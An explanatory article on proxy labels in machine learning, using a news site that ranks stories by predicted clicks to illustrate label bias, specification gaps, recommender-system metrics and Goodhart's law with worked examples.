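# Proxy labels in supervised learning: when clicks stand in for newsworthiness

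## Labels, targets and the example of a news front page

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a machine-learning model learns to predict in place of a quality that nobody recorded. A hospital that wants to know which patients are sickest may have records only of what each patient cost. Similarly, a news site may want to know which stories matter most but have data only on how often readers clicked. Developers train on the costs or the clicks because they have no labels for sickness or importance. This practice is common and often harmless, but it causes trouble when the proxy differs from the wanted quality in a way that changes a decision.

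### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples, each of which has features and a label. The features are the facts the model may use as input, and the label is the answer it should learn to give. In an archive of news stories, each story is an example. Its features might be the headline, the text, the topic and the hour of publication, and its label might be the number of clicks. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in a story's features and produces a guess at its label.

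Training needs a measure of how wrong the guesses are, which goes by the name of the loss. For a numerical label a common choice is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the features of story i, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the model's guess and n is the number of stories. If the model guesses 4,000 clicks for a story that drew 5,000, that story adds a million to the sum, whereas a guess of 4,900 would add only 10,000. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, describes training as gradually tweaking the parameters to reduce this sum. Newsworthiness could affect training only through the labels, which here are click counts.

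A model can reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so developers hold some back for a test. Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025), in *NewsHomepages*, trained models on 74,857 pairs of New York Times articles to predict which of the two the homepage displayed more prominently, and tested them on 18,715 other pairs. A three-way split is also common. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained on 80 percent of their data, used 10 percent to make choices during development and reserved the last 10 percent for the final scoring.

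A held-out test measures how well a model predicts the label on new examples. It doesn't measure whether the label was the right one, because the test examples are labeled the same way as the training examples. In *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021), the label was whether the New York Times had put an article on its front page, as it had with about 40,000 of the 1.8 million articles in the archive. The first test used held-out articles from that archive, so a high score means that the model can pick out front-page articles. The model was also meant to work on three collections of documents that had no front-page labels. For those, the project used expert annotators, whose judgments are a second label.

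### A front page with no column for newsworthiness

Suppose a news site publishes sixty stories a day and has room for one at the top of its front page. An editor has always chosen that story, but the publisher now wants software to pick the most newsworthy one. The site's ten-year archive holds every story's headline, text, place on the page and number of clicks, but nobody recorded how newsworthy each story was. So the developers train a model to predict clicks, and the site leads with the story with the highest prediction.

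Two of today's stories are that the city council has voted down its own budget and that a footballer is getting divorced. The model predicts 3,000 clicks for the budget story and 9,000 for the divorce, so the site leads with the divorce.

Newsworthiness is the target, the quality that the decision ought to serve, and the click count is the proxy label. (Programmers often use "target" for the label column itself, which hides the distinction.) Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its course for developers, explains proxy labels with bicycles. If a company wants to predict who owns a bicycle, a column that records ownership is a direct label, and a subscription to a cycling magazine is a proxy. The lesson warns that a model trained on a proxy is only as useful as the connection between the proxy and what it stands for. A company can check this connection by asking a few hundred people whether they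 own a bicycle. The connection between clicks and newsworthiness is harder to check because people disagree about what newsworthiness is.

### What newsworthiness means

Journalism scholars usually study newsworthiness through "news values", the criteria that a story seems to meet when a newsroom selects it. For *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) read 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers and noted which of ten news values each one met. A story could meet several. Bad news was the most common, with 442 stories, followed by surprise with 345 and entertainment with 332. Relevance to the audience applied to 209 stories, and magnitude, which covers both the number of people involved and the potential impact, applied to 165. Harcup and O'Neill then expanded the list to fifteen by adding conflict, exclusivity, drama, strong visuals and "shareability".

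The council's budget would do well on magnitude, relevance, surprise and conflict, and the divorce on celebrity and entertainment. But the list has no weights, so it can't be used to rank one above the other. It is also based on what newspapers printed, so it describes editors' habits, including commercial ones. It includes shareability because newsrooms now pick stories partly for the traffic they expect. Harcup and O'Neill also cite research at the five largest Dutch newspapers in which audience clicks affected what editors selected. Editors are therefore already influenced by some of the signal that a click-trained model would use, which makes their judgement an awkward standard for evaluating that model.

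Editors also disagree with one another, and often cannot say why. A common answer to what makes a story news is "It just is!" Harcup and O'Neill attribute much of the variation to the money and time available, the journalist's background and rank, the medium, and the audience. Two events of similar merit can get quite different prominence.

Journalists could put more of their judgment into words than the stock reply suggests. Spangher and colleagues collected real choices from several fields and compared two ways of predicting them, one from written criteria and one from a model trained directly on the texts and the choices. In journalism, the written criteria recovered at least 85 percent of what the trained model could predict. The rest may be tacit knowledge, though the researchers say only that they ruled out several other explanations. They also treat editors' homepage placements and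 readers' most-read lists as separate prediction targets. Both record people's choices, so a model that predicts either one well has learned how those people choose, whether or not they choose well.

Researchers who want editors' judgement as a label have to infer it from something visible. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) used whether a policy proposal got press coverage, and had to assume that past coverage predicts future coverage and that journalists generally agree. Welsh and colleagues used the size and position of articles on homepages. They trained a separate model for each outlet and had nine of these models sort the same lists of articles. The models for the right-leaning Breitbart and the left-leaning Mother Jones were among the pairs that agreed most, but this is weak evidence that the outlets share priorities because the Breitbart model performed poorly.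 On its own held-out article pairs, it scored 22.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while most of the outlets' models passed 60. The researchers concede that they have no "gold truth" for how an editor would rank an arbitrary list.

Four economists have tried to define newsworthiness without relying on editors at all. In the model that Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, set out, a reader must take some action whose payoff depends on an uncertain fact. Without a report, the reader acts on prior expectations; with one, the reader acts on the truth. The report is worth whatever loss it spares the reader, and a benevolent outlet runs it when that exceeds the value of using the space for something else. The economists prove that the chance of a report, under any such policy, rises with a "proper scoring rule",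 a type of formula that forecasters use to grade predictions. As a default they propose the continuous ranked probability score:

S(F, ω) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ ω])² dx

F(x) is the probability the reader gave beforehand to a value of x or less, ω is the actual value, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least ω and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0, the integral equals the square of the probability the reader gave to the outcome that did not happen. If a reader gave the council a 90 percent chance of passing its budget, a vote in favour scores 0.1² = 0.01 and a vote against scores 0.9² = 0.81.

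The score matches real news coverage fairly well. Armona and colleagues compared it with evening news broadcasts on the three big American networks between 1968 and 2013, covering stock prices, unemployment, rainfall and military casualties (some over shorter periods). The networks were more likely to cover each subject on days when its score was high. The score also accounts for some of the networks' apparent bias toward bad news. They were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen, but large rises are more common than large falls, and any change is more surprising than none. With the score held constant, the difference fell to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

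The score has serious limits as a way to pick a lead story. It needs a number and a forecast of that number, which few subjects besides unemployment have. It is also in the units of whatever it measures, so there is no fixed way to compare a surprise in percentage points of unemployment with one in millimetres of rain, and a front page needs that comparison. The default score also ignores stakes, so if readers thought the footballer's marriage 90 percent safe, the divorce scores 0.81 too. The general model can account for stakes through the losses a reader suffers from acting on a wrong belief.

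So the site has no agreed measure of newsworthiness to train on. It could pay editors to rate old stories and train on their ratings, which would be another proxy, perhaps a closer one.

### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. In their example, a robot should carry a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is running. The first two terms come from Ortega and Maini (2018), as *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) acknowledges.

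For the front page, the ideal specification is to lead each day with the most newsworthy story, which leaves open whose sense of newsworthiness counts. The design specification is the squared error on archived clicks, plus the rule that the story with the highest prediction goes at the top. The revealed specification is what readers find there over months of use, such as divorces, crashes, football and the occasional budget. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which renames the three levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour, defines goals relative to the environment, so no unique revealed objective exists. A publisher who judged the model by a quiet August might describe its aim quite differently from one who judged it by an election month.

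A system can go wrong between any two of these levels. The divorce is at the top of the page because the model follows its design, and the design departs from the ideal. A model could also depart from its design. Suppose it learned during a World Cup that the word "live" in a headline brings clicks, then put live streams of planning meetings that nobody opens at the top of the page. The newsroom would catch that within days because traffic would fall. Traffic holds up when the divorce leads the page, so the publisher's figures still look healthy.

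### Label and target, prediction and choice

Two gaps separate the accurate click model from a good front page. The first is between the label, clicks, and the target, newsworthiness. Northwestern University (2013) published an opinion piece that compared journalists' and readers' choices on a single September day at USA Today, Folha in Brazil and Tagesspiegel in Germany. At all three, journalists chose many public affairs stories, while readers clicked most on subjects such as accidents, sport and entertainment. One day is limited evidence, but an article in Communications of the ACM reports a more careful comparison. It compared the stories that journalists chose regardless of popularity with those that readers chose even though the homepage did not display them prominently. Measured this way, the difference in subject matter between the two groups' top stories grew by an average of 19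 percentage points. Ordinary click counts therefore probably understate the difference between readers' and editors' tastes, since a lead story gets some of its clicks because of its position.

The other gap, between predicting and choosing, would remain even if the publisher cared only about clicks. Google's *Framing an ML problem* illustrates it with a service that stores a video for fast delivery only if the model predicts at least 30 views. If a video gets exactly 30 views, predictions of 28 and 32 are equally wrong and have the same loss, but only the prediction of 32 leads the service to store the video.

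Adjusting a threshold would not fix the front page's problem, because the clicks in the archive depend partly on where editors placed each story. They have usually run council stories halfway down the page and stories about footballers near the top. The model's prediction of 3,000 clicks for the council budget story may be a good estimate of what it would get halfway down, but to choose a lead, the site needs to know what each story would get at the top. If the budget story would get 10,000 clicks there and the footballer's divorce 9,000, both predictions could be accurate for the stories' usual positions and the site would still have picked the lead that gets fewer clicks.

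## How practitioners choose a label

The news site's developers replaced newsworthiness with clicks in one step. Most teams settle on a proxy after trying other labels that turn out to be unavailable or hard to predict.

### From lead quality to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one such team. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

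Nobody had recorded lead quality, and the staff disagreed about what it was. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined a lead as good for a dealer if that dealer would finance it. The natural label was each dealer's past approvals and refusals. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers had told it which ones they approved, since they had little reason to. The data scientists concluded that they had too little data to train on.

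The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had them for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because American law kept it from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts then suggested a yes-or-no label for whether a score was above 500, because industry wisdom held that this greatly improved a person's chances. But many leads were in the range from 476 to 525, so their scores could be on either side of the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team decided against buying better data because they didn't know whether it would help, and two months later the company halted the project.

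By then the team had replaced quality with financeability, financeability with dealers' decisions, and dealers' decisions with a credit score above 500. Each substitution looked reasonable on its own, but the different labels would have treated borrowers differently. A model trained on dealers' decisions might still send someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people before, whereas a cut-off of 500 might keep that person's details from every dealer. But the model would also repeat whatever prejudices the dealers had, while the cut-off might have shown them some unfamiliar borrowers. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated this. A business analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead.

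CarCorp is a single case, but *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. The interviewees cared about a label's validity, meaning whether it captured what they wanted to know. They also cared whether a model could predict it, what it would cost, how easily they could explain it and whether other institutions would have the same data. They were strictest about prediction. One would not proceed unless the model reached an AUC of 0.7. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Validity has no comparable measure, and the interviewees relaxed that requirement when the stakes seemed low.

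This habit pushes teams towards whatever is easy to predict. One interviewee, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. But the model's inputs already included kidney markers closely related to the new label, so its success may have meant little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method. Another interviewee measured student "engagement" by combining several outcomes, which was probably more valid than using any one of them. Product managers distrusted the measure when it showed no improvement from their new features, and the interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data.

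Some improvised labels were still made carefully. A developer of maths software needed to identify weak readers but had proper test scores from only a few schools. The developer used students' performance on an early lesson as a proxy and checked it against those scores. A team working on animal health went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet before it had a usable definition of each disease.

### Why clicks are attractive

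Clicks have nearly everything these data scientists looked for in a label. The web server already records them, so they cost nothing per example. They arrive within seconds and cover every visitor. Medical spending similarly appeals to hospitals because their billing departments already keep the records.

An editor's considered judgment is much more expensive than a click. The two journalists who labelled articles for *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* earned about $20 an hour. If an editor at that wage takes three minutes to read and rate a story, each rating costs a dollar. The news site's archive, at sixty stories a day for ten years, holds about 219,000 stories. Rating them all once would cost $219,000 and take one person more than five years, and the site would want several ratings of each story because editors disagree. The site could afford 5,000 ratings, but the model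 would then have only that many examples to learn from instead of 219,000.

Asking readers is cheaper, but few of them answer. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees), notes that people don't come to a platform to fill out surveys. Frequent surveys make them less willing to respond, and those who do respond differ from those who don't. A company can train a model to predict everyone else's answers, but the predictions are rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises what staff from seven large platforms told a later workshop. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

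Clicks also suit A/B tests, in which a company gives a random group of users a changed version of the product and compares them with a group that kept the old one. The tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so a label that takes a year to arrive is no use in them. They also need large numbers. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is

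n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation, the usual spread between individuals. With that many people, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes 6,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 160,000, all of whom must answer the survey. A large site gets that many clicks without asking anyone. An internal Facebook document described the company's surveys of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

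### From star ratings to weighted sums

Early recommender systems learned from ratings rather than clicks. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. These ratings were fairly direct labels because people stated their preference after reading the post or seeing the film. But most people didn't bother to rate things, so designers turned to behaviour, and by the mid-2000s Google News was using each user's click history to choose stories.

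Clicks ended the shortage of labels, but people click before they read the story, so click labels favor stories with promising headlines whether or not the stories deliver. Partnership on AI observes that clickbait exists only because what users click differs from what they value.

In a 2012 post, YouTube conceded that its recommendations had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails. That March it switched to watch time, the minutes a viewer then spent on the site, including on later videos. In Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*, Goodrow recalled that the switch was scary because the company was deliberately lowering the number all its staff had been working to raise. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention, the rate at which users keep coming back, rose in the longer term.

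Watch time has faults of its own. People can spend a long time on something they later wish they had skipped, and *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes it as unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or promotes videos that viewers don't value in retrospect. Creators can also try to game it. Some had made their videos longer to gain minutes, and others had made them shorter so that more viewers would finish; YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work. The equivalent label for the news site would be minutes on the page, which favours a long feature over a four-paragraph story on the council's budget.

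Most large platforms now predict several behaviours at once and add them up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one behaviour, such as a click or a comment, and each w is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose the news site gives a click a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. For the budget story, the models predict that 3 percent of visitors will click, 0.5 percent will comment and 0.2 percent will share, so its score is 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.12. For the story about the footballer's divorce, they predict 9 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, so its score is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11, and the budget story ranks higher. If the designers halve the weight on comments, the budget story's score falls to 0.095 and the divorce story's to 0.105, so the divorce story ranks higher.

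A weighted sum of behaviours keeps any one of them from determining the label on its own, and it lets designers count an effortful act for more than a casual one. But the archived data don't include the right weights. Platforms would like weights that maximise retention. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding them by experiment takes many large, long tests, while estimates from ordinary usage data are biased because users differ in ways the data don't show. The behaviours are also ambiguous. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds* (2025) points out that people comment both on posts they like and on posts they hate. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

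Surveys have since returned as one more term in the sum. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's older rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules flagged. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 percent. Because the survey collects only thousands of answers a day, this model relies on the main system's engagement predictions as inputs.

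### Editors' decisions as labels

The news site could train on its editors' past choices instead of its readers' clicks, as CarCorp hoped to do with its dealers' decisions. Past decisions are also proxies, though they seem closer to expert judgment. They depend on what else was available that day and on what the person deciding happened to know.

*Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* used the New York Times front page as its label. It trained four kinds of model on weekday articles from 1987 to 2001 and tested them on articles from 2001 to 2007, about 11,000 from the front page and 210,000 from inside. The best, a language model called RoBERTa, reached an AUC of 0.93, and a simple model based on word counts reached 0.85. A journalist who had been present when a national newspaper laid out its pages then judged whether documents from other collections deserved a reporter's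 time. RoBERTa scored 0.88 against those judgments on state bills and 0.70 on court opinions. A related model called BERT had the best score on Los Angeles city council items, 0.79. These last three scores are rough because they rest on one person's view of 100 documents per collection.

The models partly learned how the Times arranges its pages. BERT gave high attention to words such as "threatens" and "stunned" in front-page articles, and to "Suffolk", "Connecticut" and "Knicks" in the rest. Local news often runs in the paper's Metro section, so a model trained on this label might score a story about the council's budget lower because it is local. The label also leaves out every story the paper never printed. It counts the front of the business section as an inside page, and it counts weaker stories that reach the front page on quiet days the same as any other front-page story.

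Press coverage has similar gaps as a label. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* labeled proposals before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors by whether the San Francisco Chronicle had covered them. No record linked articles to proposals, so the study used a matching system, which had an F1 score of 68 against pairs that journalists had matched by hand. Many of the labels were therefore a model's guesses. A language model that predicted coverage from a proposal's text alone had an F1 score of 16.2, which rose to 25.1 when it also used what people said about the proposal in meetings. Low scores are unsurprising when the Chronicle covers only 2 to 6 percent of the proposals at a meeting. A more serious problem is that councils sometimes tuck important measures into parts of the agenda that get little discussion, according to journalists consulted for the study. If reporters miss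 such a measure, it is labeled as not newsworthy in the training data.

Spangher, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences*, had far more editorial decisions to work with, in 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages. They still had to decide which feature of a layout shows that an editor preferred one article to another. They tried three rules on the New York Times homepage, trained models on the labels each rule produced, and compared the results with the choices of three journalists on 100 pairs of articles. The scores below are for DistilBERT, a small language model that did best overall.

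| Rule for which article the editor preferred | F1 on the rule's own labels | F1 against journalists |
|---|---|---|
| The larger one | 93.1 | 31.1 |
| The one nearer the top or left | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| Size and position combined | 75.2 | 70.4 |

A team that chose the label its model predicted best would have chosen size, the worst of the three labels by the journalists' standard. The journalists agreed with one another only moderately (0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no model could have matched all of them. Where clicks already influence editors, a model trained on placement learns indirectly from clicks.

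### Hard to measure, or profitable?

People who study recommender systems disagree about why engagement became the standard label. Some think it was the best available substitute for value, which is hard to measure. Others think the label fits what companies want, because engagement earns money, and looks like a mistake only from the user's side. Companies should welcome a better label if the first view is right, but they may not if the second is.

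Designers began with ratings, a more direct label, and gave them up because they couldn't collect enough, which supports the measurement view. Partnership on AI says that engagement dominates under every business model, even at the BBC, which doesn't depend on advertising to British audiences. The BBC's case counts against advertising as the sole cause but not against incentives in general, because a public broadcaster also has to show that people use it.

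The Knight-Georgetown Institute supports the incentive view, arguing that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage and that investors reward companies for delivering large audiences to advertisers. More time on the site also yields more data for targeting ads. The report lists companies' descriptions of their systems, including TikTok's two key metrics, retention and time spent. These descriptions show what the platforms optimise, which both sides accept, but not why they chose it.

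When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. That gives a business that sells advertising a strong reason to keep ranking by engagement. In its 2012 post, YouTube said longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and also brought more revenue for the site's partners. Gamba and colleagues think both explanations can be true. They also cite a report that YouTube designed later safeguards in ways that limited the effect on watch time, which is hard to explain by measurement problems alone.

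Longer experiments complicate the incentive view, because they suggest that companies misjudged even their commercial interest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5 percent, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later the group was more active than other users by most metrics, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks could easily have been misleading. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run comparisons of at least twelve months and to disclose the metrics by which they judge product teams.

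Meta's survey model raised total engagement by 5.2 percent and improved retention, so it doesn't show whether a platform would adopt a label that users plainly preferred but that permanently reduced their usage. Platforms do accept short-term losses for the sake of quality, but Cunningham and colleagues list pressure from advertisers, regulators and app stores among the possible reasons, along with ethics. Recommender systems probably began using behaviour as a label because of measurement problems, but incentives seem to better explain which replacements lasted, since watch time and Meta's survey score both kept people coming back. If the news site depends on advertising, its click model may serve the publisher's aims rather well, and an editor who proposes a better label will have to justify the lost traffic.

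## What a model trained on clicks learns

With enough data, a model trained to predict clicks learns to predict the average number of clicks for stories with the same features. If some kinds of story draw more clicks than their newsworthiness warrants, the average includes those extra clicks, and the model learns to predict them too.

### The average label

Suppose three stories in the news site's archive have identical features and drew 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 clicks. Because the features are identical, the model has to make the same prediction for all three. If it predicts the middle value, 3,000, the squared errors add up to 50 million. If it predicts the mean, 5,000, they add up to 38 million, the lowest total possible.

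The same holds for any set of stories with the same features. For a guess p,

E[(p − Y)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (p − E[Y | X = x])²

Y is the label, X is the set of features, and E[Y | X = x] is the average label over all stories with features x. The variance term is the spread of labels among those stories, which the guess does not affect. The last term is zero only when the guess equals that average.

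For yes-or-no labels, such as whether a visitor clicks, developers often use log loss instead. If p is the predicted probability of a click, the loss is −log p when the visitor clicks and −log(1 − p) when the visitor doesn't. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives a short proof that the expected log loss also splits into a part that the prediction can't affect and a part that is zero only when p equals the true probability. If 9 percent of visitors click on a certain kind of story, the best prediction is therefore 0.09. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Savage (1971) with the general result, which covers a family of losses. Absolute error is outside that family, and a model that minimises its average learns the median, which is 3,000 in the example.

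Real models only approach the expected label. Getting close requires a flexible enough formula, a training procedure that finds the minimum of the loss, and many examples of each kind of story. Improving any of these brings the predictions closer to average clicks, but not necessarily to newsworthiness.

### Random and systematic error

Write the label as the target plus an error, Y = T + e. Taking the average over stories with the same features gives

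E[Y | X] = E[T | X] + E[e | X]

If the error is random with respect to the features, it averages to zero and the model learns the expected target. If the error varies with the features, the model learns it as if it were signal.

In a hypothetical case where newsworthiness can be measured in clicks, chance events, such as a rainy afternoon that keeps people at their screens, move a story's count by about 2,000 in either direction. Celebrity stories also draw 4,000 more clicks than their newsworthiness warrants. Averaging 100 celebrity stories reduces the error from chance to about 200 clicks, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 20, but both averages still include the 4,000 extra clicks. A model trained on a bigger archive therefore still overrates celebrity stories, and its estimate of the extra clicks only becomes more precise.

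Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, created such an error on purpose. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated the scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by random amounts, whose average they varied from 0 to 2.5 points, and trained models on the altered scores. The models had no column for gender, but they had numerical summaries of each applicant's CV, essays and letters, from which a separate model could identify gender with an AUC of 0.996. The researchers measured the bias by rewriting applications so that the same person appeared male or female and comparing the predictions. Their formula implies that about 91 percent of the added gap would reach the predictions, and the measured bias rose broadly in line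 with it.

If every yes-or-no label has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, a model can still learn the best classifier from the faulty labels. For labels whose chance of being wrong depends on both the features and the true label, Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give an upper bound on the model's extra error. The bound has one term that shrinks as examples accumulate and another that stays proportional to the noise. They also prove that no method can eliminate the second kind of error in general without some clean labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

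More data can make matters worse. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) used census records of whether people earned more than $50,000. They treated income as a proxy for something fairer, such as the income a person's skills deserve, and simulated that target by switching some women's labels from low to high until both sexes had the same share of high labels. An algorithm then chose up to 200 people whose recorded incomes it would learn from, aiming for accuracy and a small accuracy gap between the sexes. As the data grew, this gap narrowed when measured against recorded income but widened, to women's disadvantage, when measured against the simulated target. A model with ten examples has probably learned little of the error in the labels, and it learns more of that error from further examples. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in detecting offensive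 tweets, although there they deliberately used labels from the annotators most biased against African American English.

In similar experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that a disadvantaged group can be better off when the training data omit it than when they include it with mildly biased labels. So the common advice to collect more data on neglected groups may not help them if the labels are biased.

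### A front page in numbers

The size of the effect is easiest to see with made-up stories. Suppose each story has two qualities, its importance I and the curiosity C that its headline arouses. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. A story's click propensity, meaning its expected clicks relative to the average story, is

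M = 0.3I + 0.6C

Curiosity counts for twice as much as importance. Clicks also include random error, but a well-trained model with both qualities among its features still learns M. For now, let newsworthiness equal I.

The council budget story might have an importance of 2 and a curiosity of −0.5, which gives a propensity of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The footballer's divorce, with an importance of −1 and a curiosity of 2, has a propensity of −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9, so it leads the page.

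Click propensity, M, has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67. Its correlation is 0.3/0.67 = 0.45 with importance and 0.6/0.67 = 0.89 with curiosity. The top 1 percent of any normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1 percent of stories by click propensity average 0.45 × 2.67 = 1.19 standard deviations of importance and 0.89 × 2.67 = 2.38 of curiosity. If the site ranked by newsworthiness, its top 1 percent would average 2.67 standard deviations of importance.

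The click model gets the site 45 percent of the importance it could have had, while a random choice of stories would average zero. Clicks are therefore a useful proxy if curiosity is irrelevant to newsworthiness. But an editor might count it against a story if the headline arouses more curiosity than the story satisfies. If newsworthiness is I − 0.5C, the top 1 percent by clicks average 1.19 − 1.19 = 0, the same as stories picked at random. If it is I − C, they average −1.19, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean because I − C has a standard deviation of 1.41. The site would then do better to pick its lead stories at random, even though the model predicts clicks equally well under all three definitions of newsworthiness.

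A check on the labels could easily miss the problem. If newsworthiness is again I and we group the stories by importance, curiosity averages zero within each group, so clicks rise steadily with importance and seem unbiased at every level. But the error averages out in training only if it averages zero among stories with the same features. Those stories have the same curiosity, so their errors don't cancel.

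### Selecting at the top

A front page shows only the stories with the highest predictions, and choosing one lead from sixty stories is nearly as strict as taking the top 1 percent. The table gives averages, in standard deviations, for several levels of strictness.

| Share of stories selected | Importance, ranked by clicks | Importance, ranked by importance | Newsworthiness if it is I − C, ranked by clicks |
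|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.36 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Top 10% | 0.78 | 1.75 | −0.55 |
| Top 1% | 1.19 | 2.67 | −0.84 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.77 | 3.96 | −1.25 |

The importance lost by ranking on clicks grows from 0.44 to 2.19 as selection gets stricter, even though the relationship between clicks and importance stays the same. Stories reach the very top of the click ranking mostly because they arouse curiosity, so where curiosity counts against a story, each stricter cutoff does more harm.

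This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is whatever people are trying to maximise, which here is the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. The table shows the one they call "regressional" Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The losses in the table don't require the other three mechanisms, in which a relationship breaks down at extreme values, an intervention changes the relationship, or people game the measure.

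Whether selection helps or harms in the normal case depends on one number. Among stories with a click propensity above a high cutoff m, the average target is roughly

E[T | M > m] ≈ m × Cov(T, M) / Var(M)

The ratio is 0.67 when newsworthiness is I, zero when it is I − 0.5C and −0.67 when it is I − C. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when the target varies more than the error, raising the cutoff makes the proxy less and less informative about differences among the selected cases. They call this outcome "benign" because the target keeps rising with the cutoff. However, their assumption guarantees a positive ratio, which rules out the harmful version of the front page.

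Proxy errors that don't follow a bell curve can make strict selection harmful even when they are independent of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors with a power-law distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. When the target has an upper limit, stricter selection first raises the target's average among the selected items, then lowers it, eventually back to the average of the whole pool, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. They suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. With a correlation of 0.99, a site could select no less than the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is better treated as a warning than as a threshold,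 since in one of their own examples, where the target also has a power-law distribution, the harm starts only at about one in four million, while the rule gives one in 256.

Click counts probably have heavy tails, since a few stories go viral. A good model averages out the variation its features can't predict, so the front page mainly reflects the predictable part.

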